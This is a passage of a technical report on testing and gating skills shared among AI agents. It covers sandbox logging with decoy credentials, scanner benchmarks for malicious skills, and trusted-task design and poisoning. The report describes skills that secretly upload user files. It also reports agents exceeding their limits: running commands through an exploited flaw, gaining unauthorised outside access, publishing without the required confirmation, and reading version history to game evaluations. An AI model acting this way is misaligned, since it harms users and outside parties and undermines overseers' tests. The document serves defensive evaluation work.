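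SEFZ tests only rules that someone has written, plus a few general ones it always applies, such as requiring confirmation before a deletion. The confirmation rule would flag the lock-file lesson whether the lock was stale or live, because an unattended agent would delete either without asking. Tests for misleading conditions have a similar weakness, because the model that lists the conditions may share the lesson's assumption that every lock is stale.

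### Side effects and vetoes

A task with a live lock exposes the harm only if the operator checks more than the newly imported records. The sandbox can log the files an agent changes, the commands it runs, the processes it leaves behind and the outside addresses it contacts. It can also contain decoy credentials, which are keys and passwords that give access to nothing. If one appears in an outgoing message, the agent has leaked it.

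Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe such a set-up for examining suspicious skills. They create different decoys for every run, so a leaked decoy identifies the skill and the run it came from. They separate the skill's actions from those of the sandbox and the agent software, which also read files and open connections.

For the lock-file lesson, the logs could show that an agent deleted a lock belonging to a running process. This would reveal the danger even if the two processes happened not to write at the same moment and the data survived.

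An average gives too little weight to severe events, such as destroying another process's data or sending out a credential. The operator can list such events before testing and block any lesson that causes one, regardless of its lift.

A strict veto would also block some harmless lessons. If agents cause a severe event in 1% of runs without the lesson, there is a 26% chance of at least one severe event in 30 runs with a harmless lesson. A severe event should put the lesson on hold while someone checks whether the agent was following the lesson and whether the same event happens without it. The argument for a veto rests on how harmful severe events are, and none of the gates described so far tests it directly.

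Logs don't show every kind of damage. For example, an agent that follows a false pricing rule and reports the wrong total writes the same kind of file as an agent that reports the correct one.

### Inspecting the text and code

Inspecting a lesson can reveal a hidden condition that no test triggers. For example, a reviewer can see that a script sends files to a stranger only after a certain date, even if every test runs before that date.

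*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures how well automatic scanners detect malicious skills. The benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills: 703 from public sources, 27 from the scanners' own test files and 3,214 generated by a language model. For comparison, it also has 4,000 of the most downloaded skills from a public registry, which the researchers treated as benign.

The model generated each malicious skill by taking a legitimate one as a disguise and adding an attack adapted from known malicious software or collections of harmful prompts. The attacks covered 108 combinations of method, behaviour and hiding place. Some used code, some used only written instructions, and others were split between the two. An agent then ran each skill in a sandbox. The researchers kept a skill if the logs showed the expected behaviour or a second model judged that the attack was present. For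 attacks made only of instructions, they also kept skills whose attack the agent had noticed and refused, so not all of the generated attacks worked.

The table covers ten scanners in 12 configurations. "Static" means that the scanner applied fixed rules without a language model.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% |
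| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (static) | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% |
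| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Even the best detector, Sentry's full scanner, would create a lot of work. If one of 1,000 lessons submitted in a day were malicious, the scanner would probably catch it but also flag about 234 harmless ones. A fleet's own lessons might cause fewer false alarms than popular public skills, many of which install software or request access tokens, which can look suspicious.

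Most scanners had more trouble detecting attacks made only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. It caught only 35.8% of attacks that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers. In the detailed results, Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on them.

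Results on real attacks alone can mislead. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from public sources, but two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most delivered malware of the kind VirusTotal recognises. The generated skills are also biased, because each had to show its attack in a short run with a request matched to its advertised purpose. The benchmark therefore probably contains few attacks with rare triggers.

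None of these figures measures how well a scanner would detect the lock-file lesson, which has no malicious code or intent. A language model could review the lesson for unsafe advice, as in Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, but good wording can mislead the reviewer. In Li, Wen and colleagues' tests, 120 skills broke their own rules, and a language model had rated every safety rule in 46 of them as well written. An operator may learn more by asking the reviewer when the advice would be harmful and turning its answers into test tasks.

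### Confirmed, refuted or inconclusive

Zhao and colleagues combine inspection with targeted runs. Their scanner, SCS, which was new in October 2026, uses a language model to translate a skill's instructions into simple program statements, such as "read this file" or "send this data to that address". Other software checks the statements and joins them to the skill's code in a graph that shows how data moves between them. SCS labels each piece of data by how far its source can be trusted, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. Fixed rules then flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data flowing into a network request.

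Checking a skill's instructions and scripts together can expose an attack that looks harmless in either part alone. One skill for editing PowerPoint files told the agent to finish by running a "backup" script. The instruction looked routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, but following the instruction sent the user's presentation to an unknown server.

On a balanced set of 234 skills, SCS detected 95.2% of the malicious ones on average across five language models and wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign ones. These figures come from inspection alone. When the researchers scanned 66,157 public skills, SCS flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills in a sandbox, reviewed all the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious.

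For these runs, the researchers turn each suspicion into an ordinary task. If a skill might steal a private key, they plant a decoy key and ask the agent for something that should lead it to the suspicious step. Fixed rules then give one of three verdicts:

- **Confirmed:** the agent reached the step, and the logs show the suspected harm.
- **Refuted:** the agent reached the step under complete monitoring, and the harm did not occur.
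- **Inconclusive:** the agent didn't reach the step, refused or ran out of time, or the evidence was incomplete.

A run with no observed harm therefore doesn't prove that a skill is safe. A skill whose harmful step runs only on a certain date would get an inconclusive verdict if that step never ran.

For the lock-file lesson, "refuted" needs a stricter definition. In the ten original tasks, agents reach the suspicious step, deleting the lock, and no data is lost because no other process is writing. Under the definition above, the suspicion would count as refuted. An operator should also require the suspected condition, a live lock, to be present. Tests with only stale locks would then be inconclusive about the danger of deleting live ones. Even with this requirement, the verdict applies to only one suspicion about the lesson.

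### Isolating the test runs

All of these runs expose agents to lessons that nobody has cleared, and agents can do real damage during tests even without a bad lesson. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

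The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An operator should therefore test the sandbox from the inside before running any lessons. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run,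 ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

Isolation has a cost, since a sealed sandbox can't test lessons that depend on real outside services.

### Limits on when and how agents use a lesson

Once the tests have revealed the danger of live locks, the operator can narrow the lesson: "if the database is locked and the process that created the lock has stopped, delete the lock file and retry". The new wording has to pass the gate again. The operator could also offer the lesson only to agents working with the type of database used in the tests. Agents working with other databases would then miss any benefit until someone tested the lesson on those too.

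Safety rules written into a skill's text are, on their own, a weak limit on what an agent does. Li, Wen and colleagues found ten skills whose safety rules came so late in the text that agents had already begun to act on earlier instructions. Another skill specified a publishing command with a required confirmation option. The command didn't exist, so the agent contacted the web service directly and published the document without confirmation.

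The harness can enforce the limit instead. The operator could remove agents' permission to delete database locks and provide one program that deletes a lock only after checking that the process that owns it has stopped. If agents kept their general permission to delete files, some would probably bypass the program, much as the smart-home agent bypassed the confirmation step. The check could also be wrong, because on a shared drive the process may be running on another computer, where the program can't detect it. The results from SEFZ support enforcing limits outside the text, but they don't show how well this proposal would work.

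### Releasing a lesson in stages

Nobody will anticipate some conditions until they arise in real work. The operator can limit the damage by first giving a lesson to a random 1% of tasks (10,000 a day). A harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would then be expected once a day, instead of 100 times a day after a full release. The chance of it occurring at least once is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days.

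The operator can reach those 30,000 tasks without sandbox runs, but real users bear the harm, and the operator must notice it. If monitoring catches only one corrupted database in five, the operator needs 15 days for a 95% chance of catching one. On average, five databases will have been corrupted by the time the operator catches one. Some customers may not discover the damage for weeks.

The operator also has to connect the damage to the lesson. If agents without the lesson corrupt one database per 10,000 tasks, a lesson that doubles the rate would raise the expected number of corrupted databases over three days from three to six, a difference that could easily be chance. A log of an agent opening the lesson and then deleting a live lock would be much better evidence.

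The choice of tasks also affects whether conditional harm is found. Starting with customers who have good backups would reduce the damage, but live locks may never appear if none of those customers runs several programs on one database.

AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends shadow testing before a change reaches users, in which the new version runs alongside the working system on real traffic. For a lesson, this would mean giving agents copies of real tasks and discarding their results. Shadow testing protects users but requires extra runs, and a copied database contains a live lock only if the operator also copies the process holding it. AWS also recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a threshold, and regular rehearsals, because an untested rollback may fail when the operator needs it. Rolling back a lesson doesn't repair the databases it has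 already damaged. This is a vendor's advice, and it doesn't include measurements of how much harm it prevents.

A busy gate would have many lessons on trial at once. In the earlier example, the gate admitted about 95 lessons a day. If each were available to 1% of tasks for three days, about 285 would be on trial at any time, and the average task would have access to nearly three of them. The operator would then have to work out which lesson, or which combination, had caused any damage.

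## Who builds, guards and updates the trusted tasks

The trusted tasks have to represent the work that agents will do with the admitted lessons. For example, a fair test of the lock-file lesson must include databases that another process is still using. Someone has to know that such databases exist, write the tasks, keep them away from lesson authors and replace them as the work changes.

### Size and bias in FLTrust's trusted set

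Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's trusted set from 50 to 500 images on one dataset, MNIST-0.5. With 100 images, the error under attack was already close to the error of plain averaging with no attack. Larger sets reduced the error under attack only slightly.

They also biased the set by taking a growing share of its 100 images from a single class. Both datasets in the table have ten classes, so a share of 0.1 means no bias. The other figures are error rates.

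| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | MNIST-0.5, no attack | MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.6 raised the error only from 0.18 to 0.21 when every client was honest, but the adaptive attack raised it to 0.68. An operator who checked only that training still worked would have noticed little. At 0.8, the model was no better than guessing even without an attack. The server's update probably mostly improved performance on the favoured class, so honest clients' updates matched it less closely and received less weight.

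With a share of 0.8, the set still had about 20 images from the other nine classes. Cao and colleagues didn't test a set that lacked just one class. That test would be closer to the main risk for a fleet, which is that the trusted tasks may leave out a whole kind of work.

### Why a fleet's work is harder to represent

For digit recognition, the operator knows all ten classes in advance, and a person can label an image in seconds. Cao and colleagues also cite Google, which had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction. Most employees can type much as customers do, but few could write a realistic task about insurance claims or hydrology.

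Testing lessons also uses a trusted set less efficiently than testing federated learning updates. All updates in federated learning change the same model, so every trusted image helps judge every update, whereas only database tasks can test a database lesson. If a fleet does 200 kinds of work and each kind needs ten tasks, the operator needs 2,000 tasks with verifiers. At four hours per task, that would take more than four people a year.

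Random sampling favours large customers. A customer with 0.5% of the fleet's work has a 37% chance of being left out of a random set of 200 tasks. The operator can instead take a minimum number of tasks from each kind of work and report the lift for each separately. Weighting those results by volume gives the overall average.

### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

A lesson may help less on new tasks than on the trusted ones, even when both come from the same kind of work. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks, which included spreadsheets, software repairs and medical questions. Five methods repeatedly revised a skill after practice on training tasks, and one wrote it in a single step. The researchers used validation tasks to help choose each method's final skill, then froze it and ran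 it on test tasks.

Of the 21 final skills that improved results on the training tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. The validation tasks more closely resemble a gate's trusted set. Of the 36 final skills, 19 beat having no skill on the validation tasks, and 14 of those 19 also beat it on the test tasks. Their average gain fell from 6.6 points on validation to 4.0 on the test. Of the 17 skills that did not improve validation results, 7 improved test results.

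A validation gain was therefore useful but not strong evidence. All six medical skills gained on both sets, but only 8 of the other 13 validation gains carried over. Most validation sets had 20 tasks, so one extra success added 5 points, and several gains were no larger than that. Two of the benchmarks also used the same skills and validation tasks, so the 36 results are not independent.

In the skills that carried over badly, a fix for one task had often become a rule for all tasks. In one run, the skill told agents to create a summary file when the task required one. An edit then removed that condition, as had happened with the lock-file lesson, and told agents to always create the file. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

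Validation can also reject something useful. Piao and colleagues' own method stores a guide to writing skills and has the model write a new skill for each task. On the scientific visualisation benchmark, this method scored 1.6 points lower than using no skill during validation, but 11.7 points higher on the test, the best test result of any method.

An operator can measure carry-over with a reserve set of tasks that the gate never uses. A few times a year, agents would attempt these tasks with and without a sample of admitted lessons. The reserve tasks should come from different customers or projects, as Piao and colleagues did when they took their software test tasks from code repositories that were not used to create the skills.

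### Repeated use of the same tasks

A fixed trusted set becomes less informative each time the gate uses it to choose between lessons. Suppose an author tries 100 useless rewordings on the same 40 tasks, and each rewording changes the outcome on a fifth of them by chance. The best of the 100 will appear to raise the pass rate by about 18 points. Some of that gain is luck in particular runs, which rerunning the same tasks would reveal. The rest comes from wording that happens to suit those 40 tasks, so detecting it requires new tasks.

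In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the reusable holdout. Applied to lessons, it uses an open set of tasks that lesson authors may practise on and a closed set. The examiner compares a lesson's lift on the two sets. If the results roughly agree, the examiner reports only the open set's figure, which reveals very little about the closed tasks. If they differ, the examiner reports the closed set's figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy reports, the operator has to replace the closed set.

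Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced the Ladder in the same year, for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the best earlier one by a set margin, and even then it shows a rounded score. So an author who submits many small changes can't see which ones gained a fraction of a point by luck.

Both methods suit large test sets better than a few dozen agent tasks. Apart from a constant factor, Blum and Hardt's guarantee limits the leaderboard's error after *k* submissions on *n* examples to

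(ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

After 100 submissions, the worst-case error is about 0.11 with 10,000 examples and 0.55 with 50. The usual error is much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful with 50 tasks. The reusable holdout has a similar problem. With 50 tasks, one changed outcome moves the lift by 2 points, so noise large enough to hide that change would also obscure a lift of 5 points.

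A gate's decisions can't be kept secret either, because agents read the pool and can learn from the lessons that passed. For a small set of trusted tasks, the practical protections are hidden variants, a limit on how many decisions each task may influence, and the reserve set.

### New tools and new models

A lesson can lose its value even if nobody changes its text. If a new version of the database clears stale locks by itself, the lock-file lesson no longer helps, but it still does harm when a lock is live. A lesson may also become unnecessary when a new model already does what it teaches.

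In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied when to retire a skill for a particular model. They published 1,251 public skills, with a generated task for each and results from four models. They would retire a skill if the model scores at least 0.8 without it on the requirements that depend on the skill's content. They also require evidence that the skill helps some other model on the task, because a high score may only mean the task is easy.

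Verdicts differed between any two of the models on 14% to 23% of skills. Resampling one model's runs changed only 5% to 9% of its verdicts, so chance explains little of the disagreement. Of the skills that a rule would retire for one model, 19% to 32% clearly helped another. An operator therefore needs a separate verdict for each model it uses. Adding a new model requires only runs without the skill, which cost 61% less than starting from scratch.

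A simpler rule would retire every lesson whose lift has fallen to about zero, including lessons for tasks the model fails with or without them. Wang and colleagues applied a published rule of this kind, which retires skills with a lift within 10 points of zero. Depending on the model, it removed 57.5% to 65.4% of the skills whose tasks the model failed either way. An operator might prefer to repair those lessons or keep them for other models. But the better rule has no measured advantage in use yet. Deleting the skills that either rule retired caused no detectable loss on Li and colleagues' benchmark.

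The same study supports testing each lesson on several tasks. Across 124 skills with two tasks each, the correlation between the lift on one task and the lift on the other was only 0.15. For retirement decisions, the estimated error rate was 11.4% with one run on each of three tasks, compared with 16.1% with three runs on one task.

Once agents always pass a task without help, it can no longer show that a lesson helps, but it can still show that one does harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends moving such tasks into a regression suite, which checks that agents can still do what they used to do. The operator then needs harder tasks to measure whether lessons help.

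### Turning incidents into tasks

In its guidance on testing coding agents, Anthropic recommends that a platform engineer collect 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with its accepted outcome. The tests run whenever someone changes the agents' instructions or skills. After each production incident, the team that owned it writes a new task, which stays in the suite.

This is enough to catch large failures. Under the assumptions of the earlier power calculation, 50 tasks with one attempt in each arm reliably detect a loss of about 15 points, but only if all 50 involve the lesson's subject. Anthropic says a small set is enough at first because early changes have large effects, but that mature agents may need more tasks.

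In one of Anthropic's examples, an insurer's agents are instructed not to log the contents of requests or responses. Someone removes the instruction because other safeguards appear to cover it. An agent then logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number, and the automatic privacy check misses it. A task based on an earlier code change includes a stricter check, which fails and blocks the edit. Tasks like this would also let useful warnings pass the gate.

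After a database is corrupted, the affected team could write a task with a live lock, and the operator could rerun every database lesson in the pool on that task. Testing 50 lessons three times each, plus three baseline runs shared by all of them, would take 153 runs and cost about $31.

Tasks built from past incidents cover only harms that somebody noticed, and a set made up mainly of these tasks no longer resembles ordinary work. The operator should therefore report results on incident tasks separately from the average lift.

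### Choosing a keeper

Any of four parties could keep the trusted tasks: the operator's staff, the teams or customers whose work the tasks represent, a skill registry, or an outside examiner.

| Keeper | Who knows the work? | Who can see the tasks? | Does the keeper gain from admission? | Who pays? | Who answers for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Staff know common work well, rare conditions less | Test staff and some engineers | Yes, if managers reward faster agents | Operator | Operator |
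| Teams or customers | They know their own work best | The task writers and perhaps their agents | Yes, for their own agents' lessons | The team, unless the operator compensates it | Operator for the release, team for a faulty task |
| Registry | Publishers know their own products | Publishers, if they supply the tasks | Yes, if it wants a large catalogue | Registry or publisher | Depends on the registry's terms |
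| Outside examiner | The examiner knows little at first | The examiner | No, unless lesson authors choose and pay it | Whoever orders the test | Examiner for the test, operator for the release |

A customer who runs several programs on one database knows about live locks from experience, and the operator's staff may not. But that customer has little reason to spend days writing tasks that mostly protect other customers. The operator could pay for this work or offer something else in return, such as testing every new lesson on the customer's tasks before releasing it to the customer's agents.

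Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own tests and reports that the most effective was to have dedicated teams own the infrastructure while domain experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. It published no measurements to support this, but this is consistent with the table. For a fleet, teams and customers could contribute tasks, while a separate test group could keep the hidden variants and run the gate. An outside examiner could check a sample of decisions. The operator should still be responsible for every release, because it controls what enters the pool.

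Lesson authors should not also control the tests. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* bars authors from reviewing their own skills but has them submit three to five test queries for each one. A reviewer can add queries but still starts from the author's idea of what might go wrong. Anthropic's guidance for coding agents has the team that owns a change approve it, although an automatic check enforces the pass rate.

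The agents must also have no access to the tests. Anthropic's sample script removes the test files from the agent's working copy before each run and grades the result from a separate copy. Anthropic had found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history of earlier attempts.

### A registry where publishers write the tests

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how the company's skill registry works. A publisher writes the skill and a set of tasks for it. NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator then scans the skill for security risks, looks for duplicates, and runs agents with and without the skill. The publisher also completes a card that names the skill's owner and known risks. The last step before release is a digital signature over the exact folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature proves only that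 the released skill is the one someone signed, not that it is safe.

NVIDIA takes each skill from the product team or code repository that owns the capability, so the people who know the product best can also write the skill's test. NVIDIA's *Eval Datasets* puts the tasks in the skill's own folder, along with optional settings for the pass mark and the publisher's own grading program. None of the pipeline's eight steps uses tasks hidden from the publisher.

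The pass rule doesn't require a skill to improve performance. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* passes a skill that meets the standard on every measure with at least one supported agent, and treats the change from the baseline as diagnostic evidence. A useless skill could therefore pass on easy tasks. Reviewers in the NVIDIA pipeline are told that a skill is not ready if it doesn't improve performance, so a careful reviewer could still stop it.

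In August 2026, NVIDIA published results for more than 300 of these skills. The average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Instructions for specialised products may well help that much, but publishers who write their own tests can choose tasks that favour their skills. NVIDIA found that the product, the tasks and the design of the test mattered more than the harness. It tested 85% of the skills with only one attempt per task, so the scores of individual skills are uncertain.

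OpenClaw, an NVIDIA partner, is piloting SkillEvaluator on ClawHub, a public registry, and displays the test results for skills from official organisations. Users can see these results before installing a skill, but an operator would still have to repeat the test on its own work.

### Tasks written by agents

Language models could make a large trusted set much less work to build, and NVIDIA's software can already generate tasks from a skill's text. But tasks generated from a lesson's text may leave out what the lesson leaves out, such as live locks. NVIDIA tells publishers to treat the generated tasks as a starting point and edit them freely.

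A riskier option is to rewrite a task's expected result to match what an agent did. If the agent deleted a live lock and imported its records, the new expected result could count this as success. NVIDIA reduces the risk by letting publishers list required behaviour in a separate file, which takes priority over the agent's record. The file can only guard against dangers the publisher has thought of.

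Generated tasks can also contain their own answers. Wang and colleagues had a model write tasks for the skills in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and in 90 of the 182 usable tasks, the text included the answer to at least one requirement. An agent without the skill could read those answers, so its score would be too high and the skill's lift too low.

As a precaution, they had the tasks in their main dataset written by a model from a different family than the main model under test, and another check rejected tasks that agents could not perform as written. An operator could do the same and have a person review each verifier. The operator should also exclude records of task-writing sessions from the process that produces lessons, since an agent could otherwise write a lesson containing the answers to tasks it wrote.

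### Insider poisoning and levels of trust

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its trusted set is poisoned, either through data from the internet or by an insider. They suggest having employees create the set, which keeps out bad internet data but doesn't stop a dishonest employee from poisoning it. Their experiments varied the set's size and bias but always used clean examples.

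Small groups of trusted tasks are easy to tamper with. If a fleet tests all its database lessons on the same ten tasks, an insider who alters three of the verifiers can add up to 30 percentage points to a lesson's lift. Leaving out a task is even easier. If no task includes a live lock, the gap looks like an ordinary oversight, and the test logs contain nothing suspicious.

The operator can require a second person to approve every new, changed or deleted task, and can keep a history of who did what. It can also submit lessons it knows are harmful and check that the gate rejects them. This check would reveal a weakened verifier, but only for harms the operator already knows about.

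For future work, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the trusted set into subsets with different levels of trust and giving more influence to the most trusted. A gate could adapt this by letting only reviewed tasks count towards admission. Failing a less trusted task, such as one that a customer or an agent wrote, could put the lesson on hold until a person examines it. A customer could then warn about a danger but could not use its tasks to get its own lessons admitted. Because a customer could still delay other customers' lessons with unfair tasks, the operator would need to record who wrote each task and stop accepting tasks from anyone who abuses this.

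### Confidential customer data

Real tasks often contain private information, like the phone number in the insurer example. Replacing real records with invented ones protects customers, but can remove the unusual conditions that made the tasks valuable. An operator who copies the structure of a customer's database and fills it with invented names and amounts should also preserve the way programs write to it.

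Alternatively, the customer could run the trials on its own computers and return only the scores, much as clients in federated learning keep their data and send updates. The operator could not then check the verifier or the transcripts. A careless or dishonest customer could report false results, so one customer's scores should not be enough to admit a lesson for everyone. Those scores could still be enough to keep the lesson away from that customer's agents.

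Confidential tasks also limit what an examiner can publish. The public record that Chettupalli and Dingari propose works for generated tasks, but a public record of real tasks could expose customers. An outside examiner could inspect the real-task records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings.

### Appeals against secret tests

A lesson's author can't easily challenge a rejection without seeing the trusted tasks, but an author who has seen them can more easily tailor a lesson to the test. The operator can describe the type of failure without revealing the task. For example, the operator could say that following the lesson damaged data that another process was writing, and provide a new practice task with the same condition.

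The explanation of a rejection should also distinguish evidence that the lesson does harm from a lack of evidence that it helps. A strict gate with few tasks rejects most lessons that help only modestly, and those lessons need more testing rather than rewriting. On appeal, someone who had no part in the first decision could check the verifier and repeat the trial on new tasks. The retest would still count as another attempt at the same lesson and would have a smaller error allowance.

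Published rules already let people overrule some automatic checks. Under Anthropic's enterprise rules, an organisation's owners can allow some skills that failed the security scan. At NVIDIA, publishers must fix a high-risk finding or record why it is acceptable. Both rules concern security scans, whose findings people can read, so neither establishes how to handle an appeal against a secret test.

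In a fleet, a lesson's author is an agent, which won't appeal a rejection unless someone has built a way for it to do so. A customer may have reason to object but never learn that the gate rejected a useful lesson. The operator can have staff review a random sample of rejections each month, particularly those from unusual kinds of work, where the trusted tasks are most likely to be inadequate.
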